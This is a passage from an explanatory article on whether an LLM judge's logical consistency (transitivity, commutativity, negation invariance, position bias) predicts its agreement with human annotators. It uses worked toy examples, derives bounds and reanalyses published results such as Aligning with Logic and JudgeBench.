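# Does an LLM judge's logical consistency predict its agreement with human annotators?

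## What do consistency and human agreement mean for an LLM judge?

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates answers written by other models or people. In pairwise comparison, the usual set-up, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better one or declares a tie. A judge can also score one answer at a time, sometimes with a reference solution. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described these variants and named the practice. Developers now use LLM judges to rank chatbots, provide reward signals for training models, and pick the best of several answers.

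An LLM judge stands in for human readers, so the obvious test is to compare its verdicts with theirs. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) did this with six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human voter 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two human voters.

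Human votes cost money and time, so a check that doesn't need them is attractive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one, called SAGE. A full run covers 650 questions with six answers each. Each question yields 15 pairs of answers, and the judge sees every pair in both orders, which makes 19,500 verdicts in total. A cheap commercial model produces them in under an hour for less than $7. The researchers estimate that people would need 100 days and about $81,981 to do the same reading. This comparison overstates the savings a little, because people who label a benchmark need not read every pair twice, and their labels can be reused for every later judge. Even so, the difference is a factor of thousands.

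Feng and colleagues also argue that human labels are less reliable than they seem. They had 20 graduate-level annotators compare answers to 50 questions, and the verdicts for the two answer orders differed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. But a different person judged each order, so these figures mix disagreement between people with each person's own inconsistency.

A label-free check tests only whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other, because contradictory verdicts cannot all be right. There are several ways to measure consistency, and a small example shows how they differ.

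### A toy judge

In an invented example, a question has four answers, A, B, C and D, which people rank in that order from best to worst. An LLM judge compares all six pairs twice, first with the answers in alphabetical order and then with the order swapped. Each of these twelve prompts asks which answer is better, and the judge also answers a version of each that asks which is worse.

| Pair | People prefer | "Better?", alphabetical | "Better?", swapped | "Worse?", alphabetical | "Worse?", swapped |
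|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | A | A | A | B | B |
| A–C | A | C | C | A | A |
| A–D | A | A | A | D | D |
| B–C | B | B | C | B | C |
| B–D | B | B | B | D | D |
| C–D | C | C | C | C | C |

### Measures that need no labels

Formulas for transitivity, commutativity and negation invariance come from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*.

**Transitivity** is the absence of cycles. If the judge puts A above B and B above C, it should put A above C. The measure draws sets of K items at random and counts the clean ones:

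s_tran(K) = (sampled K-item sets without a cycle) ÷ (K-item sets sampled)

Liu and colleagues draw at most 1,000 sets, which keeps the sampling error to about 3 percentage points at worst. The toy question has only four sets of three, so no sampling is needed. In the alphabetical pass, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is a cycle. The sets A-B-D, A-C-D and B-C-D contain no cycle, so s_tran(3) is 3/4. The only set of four contains the A-B-C cycle, so s_tran(4) is 0.

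In the swapped pass, the verdicts form the ranking C, A, B, D with no cycle, and both scores are 100%. But this pass matches the human ranking on four of the six pairs, one fewer than the pass with the cycle.

When every pair has a verdict, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Raising the set size K therefore reveals no new kind of inconsistency. It does make sets without cycles rarer, because a cycle among three items is also present in every larger set that includes them.

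SAGE measures the same property as the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the verdicts from both orders together to form a ranking (ties allowed). The toy judge needs one change, to its B–C verdict in the alphabetical pass. The resulting ranking is C, A, B, D, which differs from the human ranking.

**Commutativity** is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer after a swap:

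s_comm = (pairs with the same winner in both orders) ÷ (all pairs)

Only the B–C verdict changes when the order is swapped, so the toy judge scores 5/6, or 83.3%. The other five pairs are stable, but the judge gets one of them wrong. It picks C over A in both orders, while people prefer A.

**Negation invariance** is the share of prompts on which "which is worse?" gets the reverse of the answer to "which is better?":

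s_neg = (prompts where the two answers are opposite) ÷ (all prompts, counting both orders)

On B–C and C–D, the toy judge names the same answer as both better and worse, in either order. It therefore fails four of the twelve prompts and scores 8/12, or 66.7%.

**Test-retest reliability** is how often a judge repeats its verdict when given exactly the same input again. Suppose the toy judge answers its twelve "better?" prompts a second time and changes one verdict, choosing D over C when the pair is shown in alphabetical order. It has repeated 11 of 12 verdicts, or 91.7%.

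Published figures often use a stricter scale. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several benchmarks and reported test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement two runs would reach by chance. The toy judge's 91.7% becomes 0.84 on that scale.

**Position bias** is a tendency to favour the answer in one position whatever its content. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) estimates it from the share of verdicts that go to the first position, which should be one half for an unbiased judge. Norman and colleagues report the distance from one half:

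position bias = |share of verdicts for the first answer − 0.5|

The toy judge picks the first answer in 7 of 12 prompts, so its bias is 0.083. The measure makes sense only when every pair appears in both orders. In the alphabetical pass alone, people would pick the first answer in all six prompts, so the toy judge picking it in five is not evidence of a heavy bias.

Position bias and commutativity overlap but are not the same. A judge that picks whichever answer is shown first on one pair, and whichever is shown second on another, has a net position bias of zero but fails the swap test on both pairs. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) distinguishes "position consistency" from "preference fairness". The direction and size of the bias also depend on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first-shown answer won the majority of runs on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge,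 and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini.

### Measures that need labels

**The human agreement rate** is the share of comparisons on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. The toy judge's verdict matches on five of six comparisons in the alphabetical pass and four of six in the swapped pass, so its agreement rate is 9 of 12, or 75%.

Papers differ over what counts as the human label in that ratio. The MT-Bench figures give the chance that the judge agrees with one randomly chosen voter. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, compares the judge with the majority vote of its annotators, which reduces the effect of individual quirks. Liu and colleagues use whatever annotations their datasets supply.

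How ties are counted matters even more. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with humans drops from 85% to 66% when tied votes count, and agreement between two people drops from 81% to 63%.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects agreement for what two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in its own usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. For the toy judge, p_o is 0.75. People choose the first answer for 6 of the 12 prompts and the judge chooses it for 7, so p_e is (6/12 × 7/12) + (6/12 × 5/12) = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

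In the alphabetical pass alone, people always prefer the first answer and the judge prefers it five times in six, so p_o and p_e are both 5/6. Kappa is therefore 0, although the judge agrees with people on 83% of the pairs. Norman and colleagues had this problem with RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The standard loading script always put the chosen answer first, and kappa was 0 for every judge. After they randomised the positions, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

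Norman and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matches the human label on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons but has a kappa of only 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which explains only part of it. With two possible outcomes and chance agreement near 50%, a match rate of 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.70. The rest of the gap is probably because the 84.9% excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa includes them. With three outcomes and chance agreement near one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in the original MT-Bench data.

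### What guessing would score

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what a judge would score by guessing. K items make K(K−1)/2 pairs, and each pair can go two ways, so there are 2^(K(K−1)/2) possible sets of verdicts. Only K! of them (K × (K−1) × … × 1) are transitive, meaning that they correspond to a ranking.

| Items (K) | Pairs | Possible sets of verdicts | Transitive sets | Coin-flipping judge's s_tran(K) |
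|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |

*Aligning with Logic* gives the number of possible sets of verdicts on K items as 2^K. That must be a mistake, because five items would then have 32 possible sets, fewer than the 120 rankings they can form.

The toy judge's 75% on s_tran(3) is therefore what random choices would average, while 75% on s_tran(5) would be far above chance. Scores from different formulas aren't comparable either. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, also had models compare four options in every order, but they scored transitivity by tracing which options can be reached from which others. Their random baseline is 59.4%, compared with 37.5% for s_tran(4).

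The table below compares the toy judge with two simpler baselines, a fair coin and a judge that always picks the first answer. The transitivity rows use the alphabetical pass, and the coin's values are long-run averages.

| Measure | Needs human labels? | Toy judge | Fair coin | Always picks the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_tran(3) | No | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| s_tran(4) | No | 0% | 37.5% | 100% |
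| Commutativity | No | 83.3% | 50% | 0% |
| Negation invariance | No | 66.7% | 50% | 0% |
| Test-retest (share repeated) | No | 91.7% | 50% | 100% |
| Position bias | No | 0.083 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Human agreement rate | Yes | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a judge that always chooses the first answer without reading either one gets a perfect score for transitivity, because its choices reproduce the order of the list. It also gives the same verdict every time it is asked the same question. Only the tests that swap the answers or negate the question detect the problem. The 50% baseline for human agreement assumes that nobody declares a tie. With ties as a third option, guessing gets about 33%.

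### Three meanings of "consistent"

Papers call a judge "consistent" when it repeats a verdict, when it keeps its verdict after the answers swap places, or when its verdicts form a ranking. These are separate properties, as the always-first judge shows, and papers use conflicting names for them. Norman and colleagues use "self-consistency" for repetition, measured as the share of runs that match the judge's own majority verdict on an item. Feng and colleagues use the same word for keeping a verdict after a swap, and reserve "logical consistency" for forming a ranking. Liu and colleagues use "logical preference consistency" for transitivity, commutativity and negation invariance together, and call repetition "self-agreement".

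Liu and colleagues measure self-agreement by sampling ten reasoned answers to the same prompt, with the model's randomness setting raised to 0.7, and taking the share that match the majority. That share can't fall below 50%, and coin flips would give a baseline of about 62% on average.

Keeping the same verdict when the two answers switch places is the consistency property with the most names. It is called commutativity, position consistency and, in Zhao and colleagues' paper, asymmetry. Flip rate, conflict rate and SAGE's "intra-pair instability" instead measure how often the verdict changes. A verdict can change after a swap because of position bias or because the judge's verdicts vary at random. A judge that flips a coin, for example, scores 50% on commutativity with no position bias. Separating the two causes requires running the judge several times in each order.

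### Preference labels and correctness labels

The labels come in two kinds. A preference label records which answer people liked better. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena both have preference labels. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and vote for the reply they prefer. A correctness label records which answer is objectively right, and it can come from an answer key or a program, without human votes.

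Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, the best-known benchmark with correctness labels, because they distrusted crowd votes on hard questions. They argue that people pressed for time may favour the answer that sounds more plausible or is longer. They had GPT-4o answer difficult exam, logic, mathematics and programming questions several times, checked each answer automatically, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This produced 350 pairs, with 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, style reveals little about which one is correct.

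A high score on JudgeBench means that a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. This is accuracy rather than human agreement, and a judge can do well on one and poorly on the other. In Norman and colleagues' results, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Some newer papers keep the two kinds of label separate. *JudgeProfile* (2026), for example, puts Arena votes under human preference and JudgeBench under a category of its own, for labels that the benchmark supplies. In other papers, "agreement with human labels" sometimes covers both.

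JudgeBench's scoring rule also requires consistency. Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and count it as wrong if it picks a different winner after the swap. They treat 50% as the random baseline, which is correct for a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps that answer after the swap. A judge that guesses independently for each order would be right both times for only 25% of pairs. Under this rule, the toy judge would get credit for A–B, A–D, B–D and C–D but none for B–C, so its score would fall from 75% to 66.7%.

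## How much agreement does consistency guarantee by logic alone?

An LLM judge's contradictory verdicts cannot all match the human labels, so inconsistency limits how much the judge can agree with annotators. Consistency does not guarantee any minimum agreement, because a judge can be consistently wrong. For commutativity, the exact limit follows from the definitions. The link between transitivity and agreement also depends on how the judge makes its errors.

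### A changed verdict counts as half a match

Suppose that every human label names a winner, that the judge must name one too, and that it sees each pair in both orders. If its verdict changes after the swap, it has chosen each answer once, so exactly one of its two verdicts matches the label. If the pair is stable, both verdicts match or both miss. Write c for commutativity, a for the judge's accuracy on stable pairs, and H for the human agreement rate over both orders. Then:

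H = c·a + (1 − c)/2

The toy judge has five stable pairs out of six and gets four of the five right. Its H is (5/6 × 4/5) + 1/12 = 0.75. Counting the correct verdicts among its twelve gives the same figure.

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the role of commutativity easier to see:

H − 1/2 = c·(a − 1/2)

A judge's advantage over guessing equals its advantage on stable pairs multiplied by its commutativity, or H − 0.5 = c(a − 0.5). If a is 0.8, raising c by ten points raises H by only three points. If a is 0.6, H rises by one point, and if a is below 0.5, H falls. These figures assume that a stays fixed as c rises, which probably overstates the gain, since the last pairs to become stable are likely to be the hard ones.

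Setting a to 1 gives the ceiling, (1 + c)/2. Setting it to 0 gives the floor, (1 − c)/2.

| Commutativity (c) | Lowest possible H | H at a = 0.8 | Highest possible H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 65% | 75% |
| 70% | 15% | 71% | 85% |
| 80% | 10% | 74% | 90% |
| 90% | 5% | 77% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The floor and ceiling are c apart, so a lower commutativity narrows the possible range of H. A judge with c = 0 has an agreement rate of exactly 50%, while a judge with c = 1 could have a rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. The more commutative of two judges can also agree with people less often. A judge with c = 0.9 and a = 0.7 agrees with people on 68% of verdicts, and one with c = 0.7 and a = 0.8 agrees on 71%.

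Real judges can have a low c and a high a. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare passages retrieved for search queries, using two test collections, DL2019 and DL2020. Depending on the model, swapping the order of the passages changed the verdict on about 24% to more than 45% of pairs. On the remaining pairs, every model was right at least 85% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen reached 93% on DL2020. By the formula, a judge that changes its verdict on 45% of pairs cannot exceed 77.5% agreement, even if all its other verdicts are right. With a = 0.85, it would reach about 69%.

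The equation depends on the test's setup. If H covers only one presentation order, the unstable pairs might all match the human labels or all miss them, and the ceiling no longer applies. The toy judge's one unstable pair, B–C, matches in the alphabetical pass and misses in the swapped one, so the two passes score 5/6 and 4/6. Choosing the order at random for each pair makes the equation hold on average. If the judge may declare ties, a verdict that changes from "A" to "tie" can match the label once or not at all. The ceiling still holds, but the floor can drop to zero.

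JudgeBench's stricter rule gives no credit for an unstable pair, so its score is c·a. At a = 0.8, a ten-point increase in commutativity raises the score by eight points instead of three. Part of any correlation between commutativity and a JudgeBench score therefore comes from the scoring rule itself.

### Cycles when errors are independent

For transitivity, the simplest assumption is that the judge matches the human ranking on each pair with the same probability p, independently of its other verdicts. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) makes the same assumption about people, namely that each user has a true ranking and contradicts it at a fixed rate, independently from pair to pair. *BayesMallows* (2019), which describes a software package for such data, calls this the Bernoulli model.

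Take three answers that people rank A, B, C. The judge's three verdicts can come out in eight ways, and two of them are cycles:

- The judge gets A–B and B–C right but A–C wrong, with probability p·p·(1 − p).
- It gets A–C right but the other two wrong, with probability p·(1 − p)·(1 − p).

The sum is p(1 − p)·[p + (1 − p)] = p(1 − p). This is the same for p and 1 − p, so a judge that is right 80% of the time produces as many cycles as one that is wrong 80% of the time. Cycles are most common at p = 0.5, where a quarter of triples contain one.

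For five items, the calculation adds up the probabilities of all 120 rankings. A ranking that reverses k of the ten human preferences has probability p^(10−k)·(1 − p)^k. The numbers of rankings with 0 through 10 reversals are, in order, 1, 4, 9, 15, 20, 22, 20, 15, 9, 4 and 1.

| Accuracy (p) | Triples with a cycle | Five-item sets without a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 16% | 31.2% |
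| 50% | 25% | 11.7% |
| 67.8% | 21.8% | 17.3% |
| 80% | 16% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 9% | 55.1% |
| 98% | 2% | 88.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The top row shows a judge that reverses every human verdict and never produces a cycle. If it reverses the verdicts in both presentation orders and when asked "which is worse?", it also scores 100% on commutativity and negation invariance. Its human agreement rate is 0%, and its Cohen's kappa is −1 when the labels are balanced between positions. No consistency test can distinguish this judge from a perfect one, but comparing its verdicts with a few human labels would.

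### Why real judges produce fewer cycles

Liu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, compare pairs of summaries. It matched 67.8% of human labels, and 91.0% of its five-summary sets contained no cycle. If its errors were independent, that accuracy would leave about 17% of the sets without a cycle, and the model would have to be right on about 98% of pairs to reach 91%.

Part of this gap might come from assuming that all pairs are equally hard. *BayesMallows* also describes a Logistic model, in which the chance of a mistake depends on how far apart two items are in the ranking. Similarly, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking, gives each item i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ−θⱼ)). If three items are spaced one unit apart in strength, their pairs have error rates of 27%, 27% and 12%, and 12.7%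 of triples contain a cycle. If every pair instead had the average of those error rates, 17.1% of triples would contain a cycle.

Judges are less consistent on close pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six models on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after the two texts swapped places on 66% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest gaps in the teachers' ratings, and on 96% in the quarter with the largest gaps.

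Even so, hard pairs cannot explain Llama-3-8B's score. Suppose its verdicts are independent and its error rate on any pair is at most 50%, so that at worst it guesses. Cycles are then rarest if it guesses on all ten pairs in about 55% of the sets and on only two pairs in the rest. Those two pairs each consist of neighbours in the ranking and have no item in common, so guessing on them can never create a cycle. This arrangement gives the observed overall error rate of 32.2%, and 51% of the sets have no cycle. The 51% and the 17% come from counting rankings, not from Liu and colleagues' paper, and both assume that the human labels themselves form a ranking.

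The model's errors must therefore be systematic: its wrong verdicts fit together. This can happen in two ways.

**The judge may have a coherent ranking of its own.** A judge that always prefers the longer summary will never produce a cycle, whatever readers think of the summaries. Such a ranking can agree with people about as often as Llama-3-8B did. Of the 120 possible rankings of five items, all of which are transitive, 15 match the human ranking on exactly seven of the ten pairs.

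**Position bias can also produce a ranking.** The procedure in Liu and colleagues' appendix compares each pair once and shows the earlier item in the list first. A judge that always picks the item shown first therefore scores 100% on transitivity. Its c is 0, so the formula gives an agreement rate of exactly 50%.

The same bias lowers transitivity when the tester randomizes the order of each pair. The always-first judge then in effect picks each winner at random, so its expected transitivity over five items falls from 100% to 11.7%.

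Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, observed this second effect in OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. They had it compare three chatbots' answers to the same instruction. Averaging its preferences over both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer cycles than assigning the order at random. Some cycles remained even where swapping the order changed none of the three preferences, so position was not the only cause. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo was much more sensitive to position, and at least one of its three preferences changed with the order on over 96% of instructions. Even after averaging, 21% to 23% of its triples were non-transitive, close to the 25% expected from random choices.

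Llama-3-8B kept its verdict on 76.1% of pairs after the two answers swapped positions, so position could have determined its verdict on at most about a quarter of pairs. Position therefore cannot be the main explanation for the model's transitivity, which probably comes mostly from stable preferences that differ from people's on some pairs.

Google's Gemma-3-4B is much closer to the always-first judge. In Brocai and Becker's readability test, it kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the texts were swapped, and nearly all the changes favoured the text shown first. Over both orders, it must have picked the first text about 89% of the time (on the 78% of pairs where its verdict changed, plus half of the rest). A transitivity test with a fixed order would mostly have measured the order of the list. Gemma's agreement rate over both orders with labels that name a winner could not exceed 61%.

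The ceiling applies to single verdicts, but a ranking built from many verdicts can do better. Brocai and Becker built such rankings, counting each changed verdict as a tie. Gemma-3-4B's ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78% of pairs. Changed verdicts cancel out in such a ranking, and Gemma-3-4B kept 46% of its verdicts in the quarter of pairs where the texts differed most, compared with 9% in the quarter where they differed least.

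Counting changed verdicts as ties also removed every cycle, for all six models and on a second set of student essays. In nearly all the remaining violations, the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred one of A and C to the other. Brocai and Becker argue that this can be reasonable, because two gaps too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

### Counting the changes needed to restore a ranking

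A third calculation does not assume that errors are independent. *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons* (Slater, 1961) uses the same kind of measure as SAGE, the smallest number of changes that would produce a ranking. Earlier statisticians had counted cyclic triples instead. For a single triple the two measures are equal, because one change is enough to break the cycle.

We call this smallest number t. If the human labels form a ranking, correcting all of the judge's errors would turn its verdicts into that ranking, so the judge must have made at least t errors. Feng and colleagues use this argument to justify using SAGE to check accuracy without labels.

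The commutativity ceiling is a special case. When the judge sees each pair in both orders, at least one of the two verdicts on every unstable pair must change to make them consistent. If c is the share of pairs that are stable, the error rate is at least (1 − c)/2, so agreement with human annotators, H, is at most (1 + c)/2.

This lower bound can be far below the true number of errors. The toy judge's verdicts need only one change to form a ranking, but three of them are wrong. When a judge compares each pair of five items once, its ten verdicts are never more than three changes away from a ranking. The bound can therefore never prove that the judge agrees with people on less than 70% of the pairs, even if the judge is guessing or reversing every label.

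Nor does a small t limit the number of errors from above. The human ranking turned upside down is also a ranking, so the same argument applies to it. With N verdicts in total, this gives:

t ≤ errors ≤ N − t

When t is large, both limits are informative. As t falls towards zero, they move apart, and at t = 0 the judge may have made no errors or only errors. The floor and ceiling for commutativity behave the same way.

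Changing verdicts to restore a ranking does not always correct errors, either. The toy judge needs one change, to a B–C verdict that was already right, and that change lowers the human agreement rate from 75% to 66.7%.

The lower bound also fails when the labels contain contradictions. A judge that copied every label would make no errors, but its verdicts would still need changes to form a ranking. If the labels are h changes away from a ranking, the lower bound drops to t − h errors. For the pooled verdicts of Feng and colleagues' 20 annotators, h averaged 2.2 out of 30 verdicts per question on the easy answer sets and 6.5 on the hard ones. With labels like these, a judge whose verdicts needed six changes on a hard question might have made no errors.

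### Reliability limits correlation

When judges give scores instead of picking winners, a formula from psychology plays a similar role. In 1904 Charles Spearman showed that random error in two measurements weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Reliability here is the share of variation in a set of scores that does not come from random error. Suppose a judge's scores have a reliability of 0.95 and the human scores 0.60. Even if the true correlation between them is perfect, we should expect an observed correlation of no more than √(0.95 × 0.60), or about 0.755. Making the judge perfectly reliable would raise this limit only to 0.775, because most of the noise is in the human scores. If the true correlation is 0.5, the observed one will be about 0.38.

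Noise in pairwise labels has the same effect. On MT-Bench, two human voters agreed 81% of the time when neither declared a tie. Suppose every pair has one right answer and each voter independently gets it wrong with the same probability e. Two voters then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which equals 81% when e is about 10.6%. A judge that always found the right answer would match a randomly chosen voter 89% of the time. A judge with a commutativity of 80% could agree with that voter at most about 81% of the time, compared with 90% against perfect labels. These figures are rough because some disagreement between voters reflects real differences in taste.

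The attenuation formula also applies to studies that compare many judges. If researchers estimate each judge's consistency or its agreement with humans from only a few items, random error will weaken the correlation between the two. A low correlation in such a study may therefore understate the true correlation.

High reliability, however, does not guarantee a high true correlation. Liu and colleagues cite *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* (Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones, 2000) on this point. Validity means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge that scores answers purely by length gives the same scores every time, so its reliability is 1, but how well its scores correlate with human scores depends entirely on how much people like long answers.

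## What did the first study of transitivity and commutativity find?

Liu and colleagues published *Aligning with Logic* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They had posted an earlier version in October 2024 and later revised it as *Measuring, Evaluating and Improving Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. The paper claims that logical consistency has no strong correlation with human agreement, but also that commutativity correlates strongly with human preferences. These claims seem to conflict, but the first is based on comparing different models, and the second on comparing differently worded prompts given to the same model. In the main results table, the first claim does not hold for commutativity on two of the three tasks.

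### Ten models on three tasks

The ten models date from 2023 and 2024. Eight are small models with downloadable weights, including two from Meta's Llama-2 family and two from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Deepseek-chat, are commercial services. Each model compared pairs of items from three datasets:

- **SummEval** has 100 source texts with 16 machine-written summaries each. The judge picks the more coherent of two summaries.
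- **NovelEval** has 21 questions with 20 web passages each. The judge picks the passage that is more relevant to the question.
- **CaTeRS** consists of very short stories. The researchers kept 70 with at least seven events and asked whether one event happens later than another.

The CaTeRS labels record which event came first, so they are correctness labels. The swap test also works differently on CaTeRS. The judge answers yes or no to whether event X happens later than event Y, and then to whether Y happens later than X. A judge that says yes to both fails, so commutativity on this task detects a bias towards "yes" or "no" rather than towards the first or second answer.

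Liu and colleagues ran every comparison with both direct prompting, which asks only for the verdict, and chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning first. They measured transitivity on sets of five items. They calculated each score separately for every text, question or story, then averaged the results.

The table below shows the results for SummEval with direct prompting, in percent. The last column, which is not in the paper, is an estimate of how often each judge was right on stable pairs. It is calculated from the published figures using the formula H − 0.5 = c(a − 0.5), assuming that human agreement covers both presentation orders.

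| Model | Human agreement | Transitivity, s_tran(5) | Commutativity | Negation invariance | Accuracy on stable pairs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.5 | 88.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 58.3 | 86.6 | 59.3 | 84.0 | 64.0 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 61.3 | 87.8 | 52.8 | 74.1 | 71.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 95.1 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.6 | 92.8 | 66.9 | 75.1 | 73.3 |
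| GPT-3.5 | 66.3 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8 | 91.0 | 76.1 | 48.9 | 73.4 |
| Phi-3-medium | 68.8 | 96.2 | 71.0 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| Deepseek-chat | 72.7 | 93.1 | 72.8 | 84.9 | 81.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.8 | 94.8 | 78.1 | 78.2 | 80.5 |

### What the researchers correlated

For their main result on transitivity, Liu and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with a model's self-agreement on all three datasets. Self-agreement is how often a model's ten reasoned answers to the same prompt match the majority answer among them, so this result does not involve human labels. They conclude that transitivity is a useful proxy for a model's reliability. Random variation alone would produce such a correlation, because a judge whose answers vary between runs will also make choices that don't fit a single ranking.

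For commutativity, the researchers did use human labels, but they compared prompts instead of models. They had GPT-4-turbo paraphrase each task's instructions ten times, then measured each model's commutativity and its agreement with the human labels under every version. For nearly every model and dataset, the two measures were positively correlated across versions. This within-judge correlation could help someone pick a prompt for a model they have already chosen, but it does not show that the more commutative of two models agrees more with people.

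The paper calls these correlations strong but gives no coefficients in the text or the appendices. It reports a higher correlation for Llama-3-8B than for Gemma-2-9B, and the researchers suggest that Google trained Gemma to be less sensitive to wording. If so, Gemma's scores would also vary less from prompt to prompt, and a narrow spread lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same.

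A strong within-judge correlation is also expected from the arithmetic. If rewording the prompt changed a model's commutativity but not its accuracy on stable pairs, the prompts would lie on a straight line. Liu and colleagues call their finding unsurprising for a similar reason, which is that low commutativity often indicates a strong position bias.

The paper's only direct statement about transitivity and human agreement is that their correlations are below 0.05 on all datasets. It doesn't explain how the researchers calculated them. The scores in the main table lead to a different result, as the calculations below show. The researchers may have correlated results for individual texts instead of averages for whole models.

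### Earlier evidence from reworded prompts

Several of the same Cambridge researchers had already linked a single judge's agreement with human annotators to an even simpler signal, the share of its verdicts that went to answer A. In *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase an instruction and gave each version to Llama-3-8B. The judge agreed with human annotators most when the share was close to one half, and less as it moved away in either direction. A quadratic curve fitted the points almost perfectly.

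Arithmetic alone explains part of this curve. If the human labels are evenly split between A and B, a judge that chooses A on 80% of pairs must be wrong on at least 30% of them, so its agreement cannot exceed 70%. In general, the maximum agreement with evenly split labels is 1 − |judge's share of A − 0.5|, which peaks when the judge also splits evenly and falls in a straight line on both sides.

Zhou and colleagues turned the finding into a method called ZEPO, which searches for the best wording without labels. A language model proposes paraphrases, and the search keeps the one with the highest fairness score:

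fairness = −(1/J) × Σ |1/J − share of verdicts for option j|

J is the number of options. With two options, the formula reduces to −|share of A − 0.5|, the negative of the position bias measure.

The researchers tested ZEPO on qualities such as coherence and fluency in SummEval and a news-summary dataset called News Room, for a total of eight combinations of dataset and quality. They measured success by the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking of the texts and the human ranking. With ZEPO, the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral 7B and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama-3-8B. The correlation fell only for Mistral on relevance in News Room, from 0.40 to 0.38. Fairness also predicted performance better than two other label-free signals. A measure of calibration correlated less strongly with performance, and the model's confidence predicted it poorly.

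Zhou and colleagues then averaged the model's probabilities over both answer orders. This makes a judge perfectly commutative, because its verdict no longer depends on which answer comes first. On News Room, averaging alone raised Llama-3-8B's mean correlation with human ratings from 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.56 for ZEPO alone and 0.64 for the two together.

Even with the order effect removed, the correlation with human ratings on SummEval coherence ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 depending on the instruction's wording. A swap test could not have distinguished these prompts. Agreement still peaked near an even split between A and B, although the shares were now so close to one half that, by the counting argument, they hardly limited agreement. The paper doesn't explain this pattern.

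### Correlations between the ten models

Choosing a judge requires a between-judge correlation, one that compares different models. Liu and colleagues do not publish these correlations for commutativity or negation invariance, but their table contains the data. The figures below are new calculations from that table and use Pearson's r, which is 1 when points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relationship and −1 when they lie on a falling line:

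r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a model's consistency score, y is its human agreement rate, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the ten models. For commutativity on SummEval with direct prompting, the formula gives 373.6 ÷ √(651.0 × 274.6), or 0.88.

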